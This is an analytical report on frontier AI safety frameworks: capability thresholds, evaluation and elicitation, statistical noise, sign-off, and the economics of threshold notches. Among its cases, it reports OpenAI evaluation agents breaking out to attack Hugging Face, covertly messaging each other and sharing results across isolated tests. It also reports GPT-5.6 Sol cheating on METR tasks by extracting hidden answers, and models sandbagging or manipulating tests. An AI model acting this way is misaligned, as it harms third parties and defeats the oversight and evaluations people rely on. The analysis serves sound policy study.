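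| Google DeepMind, tracked level for biology | Approval after an assessment of the remaining risk | Security that the company judges adequate |
| Google DeepMind, critical level for biology or cyber | The same approval, plus a safety case | Security Level 2+, or security it judges adequate |
| Google DeepMind, critical levels for AI research | Approval and a safety case | The same review for high-risk internal uses; Level 3 or 4 security, or security it judges adequate |
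| OpenAI, High | No release until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk | Safeguards become mandatory only at Critical |
| OpenAI, Critical | Same condition as High | Safeguards must also sufficiently minimise the risk of development itself |

A safety case is a structured argument, which others can assess, that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind requires one only at its critical levels, so its tracked level for biology adds an intermediate step and makes the increase in obligations at the critical level smaller. A developer then has less reason to keep a model just below the critical level, though it gains a reason to dispute the tracked level.

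Google DeepMind also weighed security against innovation when deciding what level to recommend. It acknowledges that states might want to steal a model that greatly helps cyberattacks, but thinks automated defences and other adaptation could limit the damage. It therefore thinks security above Level 2+ would probably not be worth "the resulting costs to innovation".

OpenAI treats High and Critical models differently because they become dangerous at different times. A High model is dangerous mainly when many people can use it, so OpenAI can control most of the risk by withholding the model until its safeguards work. A Critical cyber model can attack well-defended systems without human help, so it could do damage during an internal test, which postponing the release would not prevent.

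In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold.

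None of Anthropic's current thresholds requires a halt by itself. Under its earlier policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Google DeepMind can block a release or a high-risk internal use, but its requirements for deployment safeguards do not apply to further development. OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to a halt, because development may continue only with adequate safeguards. In 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, METR compared twelve company policies and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight, as Anterola and colleagues report.

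### Words that leave the decision to the developer

If a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous biological project from 1% to 2%, one developer could say that it "significantly" helps because it doubles the chance of success. Another could say that it does not, because 98% of novices still fail. Both readings fit Anthropic's wording. Anthropic chose a more exact figure, 2.8 times, for its assessment of Opus 4, but its present policy contains no such number.

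The word "severe" is similarly open to interpretation. Google DeepMind uses it to separate its critical levels from its tracked ones, but its glossary defines neither "severe" nor "significant" harm. The "reference scenarios" in its biological threshold would narrow the meaning, but the framework does not describe them. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an attack that killed 200 people would fall under the critical level or the tracked one.

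California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk numerically, as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic declines to use a statutory definition in its policy and handles the legal requirements in separate documents. It uses "catastrophic" in what it calls the plain meaning of the word, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. An attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under California's definition but might not be under Anthropic's.

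The word "sufficient" can leave both the threshold and the duty to the developer's judgment. Under Google DeepMind's cyber definition, the developer decides how much uplift is sufficient to cross the threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, the developer also decides when safeguards have "sufficiently" minimised the risk. Two companies could therefore agree that a model is High and still release it with very different protections. According to the online critique of OpenAI's framework, the listed safeguards against misuse are sensible, but it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

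The companies defend some of this flexibility. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that it found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid. A precise test can also become useless if every new model passes it. But in February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out its former threshold for AI research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also concedes in its current policy that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

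### Putting thresholds into a common unit

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a way to compare these thresholds. They want a minimum that applies to every company and is measured the same way, with each company free to be stricter. They are concerned that a company whose threshold is weak or cannot be checked can claim to be as safe as its competitors, who then come under pressure to weaken their own thresholds.

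For misuse, their common unit is expected harm per year. They list the main ways in which an attack could happen, which they call pathways, and calculate for each one:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They do this for a world without AI and for a world with it, subtract, and add up the differences. The table uses invented figures for two pathways. It holds the harm per success constant, as they do in their main calculations.

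| Pathway | Without AI | With AI | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email fraud, $50,000 per success | 1,000 attempts × 2% = 20 successes, $1 million | 1,500 attempts × 3% = 45 successes, $2.25 million | $1.25 million |
| Network break-in, $2 million per success | 40 attempts × 5% = 2 successes, $4 million | 50 attempts × 8% = 4 successes, $8 million | $4 million |
| Total | $5 million | $10.25 million | $5.25 million |

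If the common threshold were $5 million of added harm a year, this model would be above it.

The probability of success can be the product of the probabilities of several stages. An intruder might have a 25% chance of getting into the network by tricking an employee and a 20% chance of getting in by exploiting a software flaw. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.75 × 0.80) = 40%. If the intruder then has a 50% chance of reaching the valuable data and a 40% chance of stealing it, the whole attack succeeds 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 8% of the time. Without AI, a 25% chance at the last stage would give the 5% in the table.

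The proposal also accounts for how a company releases the model. It multiplies the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for access through a public service, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the weights. With an invented factor of 0.2 for approved customers, the added harm would fall to $1.05 million, while a factor of 3 for downloadable weights would raise it to $15.75 million. A developer could therefore stay below the threshold by restricting access, which would be real restraint if the restriction worked.

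The calculation makes disagreements visible, but it still depends on judgment. If the developer estimated the chance of success at the last stage of the break-in as 35% instead of 40%, the attack would succeed 7% of the time, the total added harm would be $4.25 million, and the same model would be below the threshold. An auditor could at least find that estimate and ask for the evidence, which is harder to do with a word such as "sufficient".

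The evidence is uneven even for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central figure. To assess the models' abilities, they use results from a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, but success there does not directly measure success against real companies. They describe their own values for attack volumes, success rates and exposure factors as illustrative.

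There was too little evidence to set a minimum for biology. Cybercrime is common enough for surveys and complaints to give a rough baseline, but biological attacks capable of mass casualties are so rare that it is hard to estimate how many serious attempts there will be or how likely they are to succeed. Suppose two groups a year tried to cause a pandemic that would kill a million people. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the expected harm would be 200 deaths a year. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, it would be 2,000. A developer could defend either estimate, but only the second would meet a threshold of 1,000 deaths. For biology, the method is therefore used to identify what evidence is missing.

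For automated AI research, they propose to measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a new model departs from it. They use this instead of expected harm because faster research could contribute to many different harms. They believe a minimum of this kind would cover all three companies' wording. Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that the companies would still have to agree on the margin of error.

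### Duties that depend on competitors

All three companies let their competitors' behaviour affect their own duties. Anthropic does this most explicitly, in two commitments to delay the development and deployment of "highly capable" models, its term for those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

One commitment applies if Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The other applies if there is strong evidence that all competitors that have or are about to have such models can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

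These conditions leave a large gap. If three competitors had highly capable models and only two of them had strong safeguards, Anthropic would not be in the lead and could not say that all its competitors were safe, so neither commitment would apply. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it does not promise to.

Google DeepMind considers competitors when deciding whether a release is acceptable. If a similar public model has weaker safeguards, the company may conclude that its own release adds little risk. It may also accept less security for a model whose abilities are already available elsewhere. It recommends Level 4 security for fully automated AI research, but says the whole field must adopt it. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI likewise considers "marginal risk", the risk that its model adds to what other developers' models already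 cause.

The companies' reason is that one developer cannot make the world safe alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Google DeepMind says that its recommended security levels would have limited benefit to society unless the whole field applied them.

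This reasoning is persuasive for a single release, because blocking criminals from one model prevents little harm if they can already download an equally capable one with no safeguards. It is less persuasive as a general rule, because each company can cite earlier releases to justify its own. One weakly protected model can lower the standard for everyone, even if every company would have preferred stricter rules for all. As an internal check on such arguments, Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

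Clauses of this kind also give developers less reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold, because the consequences of crossing are less severe. When Anthropic said in November that it had met its threshold for AI research, its policy called for more security work, monitoring and reporting, but no automatic pause. Its earlier policy could have required it to stop development if the required safeguards were not ready. The company's openness in November is therefore weak evidence of how it, or any other developer, would classify a model if crossing the threshold meant stopping work.

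## Testing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

A capability threshold triggers obligations only after someone tests a model and decides what the results mean. Developers usually begin with cheap tests and move to more expensive ones if doubt remains. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) presents this order as a guide, because developers often run several kinds of test at once.

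### What triggers a test

From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to assess a model fully if it was notably more capable than the last model it had fully assessed. A model met this condition if its effective compute was at least four times higher, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts gains in training efficiency as well as added computation.

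Anthropic could not easily have avoided this trigger by taking small steps, because each new model was compared with the last one assessed. If the company had released a model with three times the effective compute of the last assessed model, and then another three times larger again, the second would have had nine times the assessed model's effective compute. The time limit covered improvements made after the main training run, which the company could not measure precisely.

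Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaces a numerical threshold with a regular schedule and the company's own judgment. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or from pursuing goals that Anthropic did not intend.

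The policy does not define "significantly". If Anthropic judged each new model to be a minor improvement, it would still have to cover the publicly released models in its next report, but people could have been using them for months by then. The policy also lets the company choose the tests.

A model may fail a test before fine-tuning that it would pass afterwards, so an early result is weak evidence of what the finished model can do. The Forum also advises developers to consider whether they can reverse a release. If later tests show a danger, a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

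### From cheap screening to full trials

The easiest check is to compare a new model with earlier ones on automated tests. For biology, developers often use LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions on knowledge an attacker might want. If the new model consistently scores below one already judged safe, the developer can usually stop testing. The developer can also stop if the new model performs like one that needed certain safeguards, as long as the same safeguards are applied to the new model.

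METR reasoned in a similar way about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It had already concluded that incremental improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated research or from a model copying itself outside its developer's control. METR judged the new model to be such an improvement, partly because its "50% time horizon" was in line with the existing trend. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated it at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

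Comparisons with an earlier model are reliable only if that model was judged correctly, and they cannot show that a model well ahead of all its predecessors is below the threshold. For such a model, testers can look for a bottleneck, a step that attackers must complete and most would fail. Suppose a lack of laboratory skill is what stops novices from making a biological weapon. If the model cannot help them carry out laboratory procedures, the danger stays low however well it answers biology questions. This conclusion does not hold if testers have picked the wrong bottleneck, for example because a novice could recruit someone with the missing skill.

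In a threat simulation, testers ask people to carry out a harmless version of a long sequence of steps, one group with the model and one without, and compare their success rates. Anthropic's two-day trial with Claude Opus 4 covered only the planning stage of such a sequence.

### Elicitation

All these tests can miss an ability that a model has but does not show. Testers try to bring it out through better prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. The Forum recommends asking for the same thing in several ways and distinguishing a model that cannot answer from one that refuses to.

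Refusals can make the more capable of two models look less capable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A tester who counted refusals as failures could have rated Astra less capable than Sol, although OpenAI considers Astra far better at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI therefore measured Astra's skill at writing exploits using the access it gives approved defenders, which has fewer restrictions than the public version.

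What a model can do also depends on how much it reasons before acting and how well it works with other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face used an extremely large amount of reasoning. They also shared discoveries across tests that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and together they could do far more than any one could alone. Testing the agents individually, with an ordinary amount of reasoning, would have underestimated them.

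Testers cannot show that they have elicited a model's full capabilities, because a user may later find a prompt or tool that gets more out of it. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can stop testing while the model's score is still under it. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from a testing team running out of time or money. Models may also underperform when tested, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that they may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

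### Noise and alert thresholds

Even a fully elicited model will score differently from one test to the next. In a hypothetical case, the threshold is 50 points and a model's true level is 55, so the model should have the stricter safeguards. If its scores are normally distributed around 55 with a standard error of 5 points, about two-thirds of them will fall between 50 and 60, and a single test will have a 16% chance of putting the model below the threshold.

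A developer can improve its chance of reporting a score below the threshold of 50 by running five independent tests and reporting only the lowest score. Each test has an 84% chance of showing the model above the threshold, so a single test gives the developer a 16% chance of a score below it. All five tests show the model above the threshold only 42% of the time, so the developer has a 58% chance of getting at least one genuine score below 50 to report.

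An alert threshold reduces this problem by requiring the developer to investigate further or add early safeguards at a lower score. With an alert threshold of 42, a single test misses the model about 0.5% of the time, and the lowest of five tests misses it 2.3% of the time. Anthropic left a similar gap between its two uplift figures for Opus 4.

An alert threshold produces false alarms. A model with a true level of 45 does not need the stricter safeguards, but it would set off the alert 73% of the time. False alarms do little harm if the alert leads only to more tests. But if the alert triggers the full set of safeguards, developers have as much reason to stay below the alert threshold of 42 as they previously had to stay below 50.

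Averaging the five scores is better than choosing one, but it reduces only random error. Suppose weak elicitation lowers every score by 10 points, so that the scores centre on 45 instead of 55. The table shows how likely the developer is to wrongly find the model below the threshold.

| Method | Full elicitation | Weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| One test, threshold of 50 | 16% | 84% |
| Lowest of five tests, threshold of 50 | 58% | More than 99.9% |
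| Average of five tests, threshold of 50 | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| One test, alert threshold of 42 | 0.5% | 27% |

When elicitation is weak, averaging more tests narrows the margin of error around an estimate that is still too low. An auditor who checks only the number of tests and the margin of error would be wrongly reassured.

### Scoring and expert judgment

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

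| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has some merit, but each also has a drawback. Counting them as failures may underestimate a model that could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, though finding a way to steal the answer also takes skill. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, even though this method seems neutral.

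If a rule had set a threshold at 48 hours, whether the model crossed it would have depended only on the scoring method. A developer could properly have chosen the lowest figure, since it came from the tester's standard method.

METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable use of expert judgment, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and outsiders cannot reproduce the conclusion from METR's own test. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

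### Who signs off

The Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it. Anthropic reviews its risk reports much as it reviewed Opus 4, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. They must share that decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report, and many of them could notice if a decision-maker ignored an inconvenient result.

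Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. However, at the end of July 2026, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*, the company divided the team's work among existing teams and had not said who now signs off on capability assessments.

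Separate teams reduce the risk that developers will interpret results in their own favour. But at both companies, the executives who make the final decision also answer for the cost of a delay. An independent tester would not have this conflict of interest.

### Why ruling an ability out is harder than proving it

Failed tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, although one verified success can show that it has it. Suppose a model succeeds at a type of attack 3% of the time. It would still fail 100 independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. A tester who saw 100 failures could not confidently rule out a 3% success rate, which would be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times. This calculation also assumes that the tester used the model as well as the attacker would.

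A rule-out is therefore an argument that the remaining doubt is small enough. It is more convincing if the model scores far below the threshold, if testers have worked at least as hard as a real attacker would, and if several kinds of test give the same result. According to Anthropic, its policy in May 2025 let a model keep the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model close to a threshold did not qualify, even if nobody had shown that it had crossed it.

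This approach places the burden of proof on the developer, which must keep safeguards in place until it has ruled out the dangerous ability. Weak evidence doesn't lift the requirement, so a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards has a reason to pay for better tests. If safeguards were required only after someone had proved the ability, a developer could delay them by testing very little.

The disadvantage is that some harmless models will carry expensive safeguards, and these will block some legitimate users' questions. The approach also depends on the developer admitting doubt. An overconfident developer, or one that wants to avoid the cost, can declare a low score conclusive.

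### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was an early case of a developer applying safeguards because it was uncertain about a model's capabilities. OpenAI did the same in July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. In the system card, OpenAI treated the agent as High for biological and chemical risks, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing in June, as its models approached the High level for biology, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

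OpenAI took the same approach to cyberattacks, announcing that it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'High'" for cybersecurity. It first gave that rating in February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In the system card, OpenAI again said that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached "High" but could not rule it out. The rating led to a legal dispute over which safeguards it required.

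OpenAI took 25 days to go from uncertainty about whether GPT-6 Astra had crossed the threshold to a finding that it had. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It immediately paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

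On 18 August, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI wrote in its own post that day only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. To support that weaker claim, OpenAI needed only results good enough to cast doubt on a lower rating, whereas the claim Forlini reported would have required it to show what Astra could do.

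OpenAI published that evidence on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

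These results are much stronger evidence than a high test score, because the model found new flaws and turned them into working attacks. But OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the published examples came from a few products, so OpenAI had to judge that Astra could do the same elsewhere. Even finding that the model had crossed the threshold therefore required some expert judgment, though much less than ruling it out would have.

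OpenAI's security costs did not jump after the finding in September, because the company had been adding controls since August. When a developer acts before it is sure that a model has crossed a threshold, the formal threshold matters less and costs rise less there. Part of the cost instead comes when the company admits that it is unsure, which gives it a new reason to delay that admission.

### The model that nobody was monitoring

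A developer can also underestimate a model unintentionally. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing it on ExploitGym, a set of difficult tasks in which agents must exploit software to find a hidden answer. The company ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have in order to learn what its models could do.

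OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring on many of its training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It said in August that it had concentrated on what it "considered the highest-risk workloads". Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had not monitored the model because it underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

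That explanation comes from a journalist's paraphrase. OpenAI confirmed the gap in monitoring in its own account of the incident but didn't give this reason for it. But its president, Greg Brockman, made a similar admission in a blog post quoted by The Next Web, saying the incident showed that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models".

OpenAI had some warning. Agents began leaving messages for one another in its systems on 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI later calculated that its improved monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

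The error was partly circular, because OpenAI decided how closely to monitor the test using an estimate of the ability the test was meant to measure. Because the estimate was too low, the company removed safeguards to see the model's full ability and had no monitors in place when that ability appeared.

OpenAI avoided having to monitor the tests, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it kept its estimate low for that purpose, and the consequences included a two-week pause in part of its training. An outsider who saw only an unmonitored model and a low estimate of its ability could not have told this mistake from a deliberate underestimate without evidence of what the staff believed at the time.

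OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains by reinforcement learning or evaluates a model at least as capable as Sol with access to tools. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. But someone must still judge whether a new model is as capable as Sol, so another underestimate could again leave a model unmonitored.

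## Working out how strongly a threshold discourages crossing it

A developer has a reason to keep a training run small, or an estimate of its model's abilities low, if crossing the threshold would cost more than staying below it. Economists have long made this comparison for tax rules, and a simple version needs only two numbers.

### Notches and kinks

On a graph of the total cost of complying with a rule against the size of a training run, a notch is a threshold where the line jumps up. At a kink, the line becomes steeper without jumping, so a developer slightly above the threshold pays extra only for the small part of its run beyond it.

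The tax scholar Shaviro (2010) illustrates a notch with a 10% tax on all the income of anyone who earns $100,000 or more. Someone earning $99,999.99 would owe $10,000 if they earned one more cent. If the tax applied only to income above $100,000, the threshold would be a kink, and someone who earned one dollar over the threshold would owe ten cents.

No one should choose to be in the range just above a notch. Under Shaviro's tax, a person who earns $105,000 keeps $94,500, less than someone earning $99,999 keeps. Take-home pay returns to $100,000 only when earnings reach about $111,111, so anyone earning between $100,000 and that amount could work less and have more money. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, a review of tax notches, calls this range "strictly dominated". He adds that the range with no one in it should extend somewhat further. A person earning $112,000 takes home only $800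 more than someone just below the threshold, and few people would do $12,000 worth of extra work for that.

A notch should therefore produce a cluster just below the threshold and a hole just above it, while a kink produces a cluster without a hole. In real data the hole is not always empty, because people cannot always adjust. Slemrod reports that many wage earners in Pakistan stayed in the dominated range, probably because changing their income would have meant changing jobs. An AI developer that has already promised a customer a model of a certain quality may also be unable to adjust.

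### A simple model

Suppose that a developer would choose a certain size of training run if there were no threshold, and that this size is above the threshold by a distance d. If the developer stops at the threshold instead, the shortfall costs it k × d². If it crosses, it pays a fixed cost, F. It holds back when

k × d² < F, which means d < √(F/k)

The shortfall is squared because the developer's loss starts near zero and grows faster as the cut in compute gets larger. The developer has already chosen the size at which a little more compute would barely pay for itself, so it loses almost nothing by giving up the last 1%. Larger cuts remove compute that it values more. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, also relies on the fact that small cuts lose little in his model of firms that shrink to escape a rule.

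As an invented example, let the threshold be 10^25 FLOP, measure d in powers of ten and count money in millions of dollars. Let F be 5 and k be 500, so a run ten times smaller than the developer wanted would cost it $500 million. The square root of 5/500 is 0.1, and 10^0.1 is about 1.26. A developer that wanted a run between 10^25 and about 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore cut it to 10^25.

A developer that wanted to use 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP (d = 0.05) would lose $1.25 million by stopping at the threshold but save $5 million in compliance costs, so it would stop there. One that wanted to use 1.58 × 10^25 FLOP (d = 0.2) would lose $20 million by stopping, so it would pay the $5 million and train the larger model. No one would train a model using between 10^25 and 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP.

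The table shows how the range changes with other values.

| F ($ million) | k ($ million) | Largest d at which the developer holds back | Plans that shrink to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0.10 | Up to 1.26 × 10^25 |
| 2.5 | 500 | 0.07 | Up to 1.18 × 10^25 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.20 | Up to 1.58 × 10^25 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.32 | Up to 2.07 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.32 | Up to 2.07 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.03 | Up to 1.08 × 10^25 |

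Because of the square root, halving the cost of crossing narrows the range by only about 29%, measured in powers of ten. Even if a regulator makes compliance much cheaper, some developers will still have a reason to stop at the threshold. The fourth and fifth rows give the same answer from very different numbers, so someone who measured the hole in real data could work out the ratio of F to k, but could not tell whether crossing was expensive or extra compute was nearly worthless.

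Suppose instead that the rule created a kink, with no fixed cost but a charge of $50 million for each power of ten above the threshold. A developer that cut its run by x powers of ten would save $50x million and lose $500x² million, so its best cut would be 0.05. Developers planning runs above the threshold but no larger than 1.12 × 10^25 would cut them to the threshold. Fewer developers would stop there than under the notch, but every larger run would shrink by about 11%.

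### What crossing costs an AI developer

F should include only costs that a developer would avoid by staying below the threshold. If a company would have encrypted its model's weights anyway, the cost of encryption gives it no reason to stay below the threshold.

The clearest published figure is Constantin's report that OpenAI's monitoring takes roughly 20% extra computing. At that rate, a developer that spends $25 million on the work it must monitor would pay about $5 million for monitoring, which equals the whole of F in the first example. If it spends $100 million, monitoring would cost about $20 million, and the developer would shrink plans of up to 1.58 × 10^25 to stay below the threshold. OpenAI's requirement depends on a model's abilities rather than its compute, so under a similar rule, d would be a shortfall in ability.

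The cost of monitoring also grows with the work being monitored, so it is not entirely fixed. Slemrod calls this kind of threshold, where the total cost jumps and then rises faster than before, a zigzag notch. His example is the Jerusalem property tax of 2010. In one zone, the owner of a flat of up to 120 square metres paid 40.68 shekels per square metre, and the owner of a larger flat paid 54.70 for every square metre, including the first 120. Crossing the threshold added about 1,682 shekels at once and made each further square metre more expensive.

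Delay can cost more than monitoring. When OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, it also put its largest training run on hold. If a company rents chips for $2 million a day and has no other use for them, two idle weeks cost $28 million. With k at 500, that cost alone would make developers shrink plans of up to about 1.72 × 10^25. Lost sales would add to it if customers bought a competitor's model during the delay, though some may wait. OpenAI's pause followed the Hugging Face attack as well as the concern about Astra's abilities, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole cost to a threshold.

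A developer that restricts access to a model loses the sales it could have made to customers who do not qualify. Safeguards can also make the model less useful to customers who do qualify, for example by blocking some legitimate questions. These losses are hard to estimate because they depend on sales that never happened.

Audits, legal advice and published reports are closer to a fixed cost, but a developer pays for some of this work only once. A company that has already written a safety framework, hired a compliance team and secured its data centres can reuse them for its next model. F is therefore largest for a company crossing for the first time, so a threshold discourages newcomers more than companies that already have a model above it.

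A developer may also face some of these costs without crossing the threshold, since the European Commission can designate a model that is below it. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance of this, staying below the threshold saves it only half of F on average. In the example, the effective cost of crossing falls from $5 million to $2.5 million, and the top of the range of plans that shrink falls from 1.26 × 10^25 to 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP.

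### Reasons to cross

Some developers gain from being above a threshold. If these gains are worth B, the developer holds back only when

k × d² + B < F

When F is 5 and B is 3.75, developers scale back only plans of up to 1.12 × 10^25 to stay below the threshold. If B is as large as F, no developer scales back.

The most important gain is probably the ability to sell a stronger model. The formula includes part of this, because k measures what a developer loses by training a smaller model than it wants. The squared term implies that this loss starts small, but it may not. When customers compare several models and buy only the best, a developer that falls slightly behind can lose a whole contract. It then faces a sudden loss whether it stays below the threshold or crosses it, and it will choose the side where the loss is smaller.

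In cybersecurity, a developer may be selling the dangerous ability itself. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. It rated the model Critical, up from High for the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber. According to the broadcaster CNA, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated high severity, and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to every approved customer of Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised security work.

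A weaker version that stayed below Critical would have been less useful to these customers. The release shows that a developer can still supply a model it has given the highest rating, although OpenAI had to choose who could use it. It does not show that crossing the threshold was profitable, which would depend on prices and security costs.

A threshold can even attract companies if crossing it brings a benefit. *Energy Tax Exemptions and Industrial Production*, a German study, found that exempting factories from an electricity tax led them to use more electricity. The effect was considerably larger when a factory had to pass an eligibility threshold to qualify. An AI rating that opened up valuable contracts could likewise encourage developers to cross the threshold for it.

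Liability and reputation may strengthen or weaken the incentive to stay below a threshold. A developer that stays below avoids the required safeguards, but victims may still sue it if its model causes harm, and a jury may not excuse it because the model was 2% below the threshold. A developer that admits to having a dangerous model may reassure customers by being honest, or it may frighten them. Kaplow points out that lawsuits and fines are less effective against small firms, because these firms may be unable to pay and have less of a reputation to lose. These pressures would then be weakest on small developers near a compute threshold, where the incentive to stay below it is often strongest.

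### Why the largest developers may ignore a compute threshold

A developer that trains a model with 10^27 FLOP would exceed a threshold of 10^25 by two powers of ten. If k is 500, stopping at the threshold would cost the developer $2 billion (500 × 2², in millions), while crossing it would cost $5 million. The developer would still cross if F were a hundred times larger. A company racing to build the best model probably has a higher k, so the true gap may be wider.

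Kaplow's model divides firms into three groups in a similar way. Firms differ in how efficiently they produce, and only those above a certain output have to follow a rule. The most efficient firms comply because they would lose too much by shrinking. Moderately efficient firms produce as much as they can while staying exempt, and the least efficient produce as much as they would without the rule.

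Some firms in the cluster are larger because of the exemption, and would have produced less, or closed, if the rule had applied to everyone. A regulator that assumed every developer just below a threshold had cut its plans would therefore overstate the lost growth, at least compared with a rule that had no threshold.

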